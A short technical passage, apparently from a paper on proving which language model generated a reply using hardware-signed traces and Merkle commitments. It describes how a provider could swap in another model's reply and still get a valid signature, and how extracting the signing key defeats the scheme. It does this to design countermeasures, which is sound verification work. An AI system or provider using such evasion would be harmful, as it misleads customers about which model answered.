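The signed statement has to cover the program that generates the reply. If the protected program only reads a session and builds the Merkle tree, the provider can give it a reply from M' and receive a valid signature on M's trace. To prevent this, the program must load weights with a known hash, draw each token from M's probabilities, record the trace during the same run, and then sign the prompt, the reply and the root together.

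For a customer who trusts the hardware, that signature is enough to establish which model wrote y, and the Merkle tree adds little. The tree also offers little protection if the hardware fails, because a provider that extracted the signing key could go back to parallel commitment. The main extra computation would be running M over each session.
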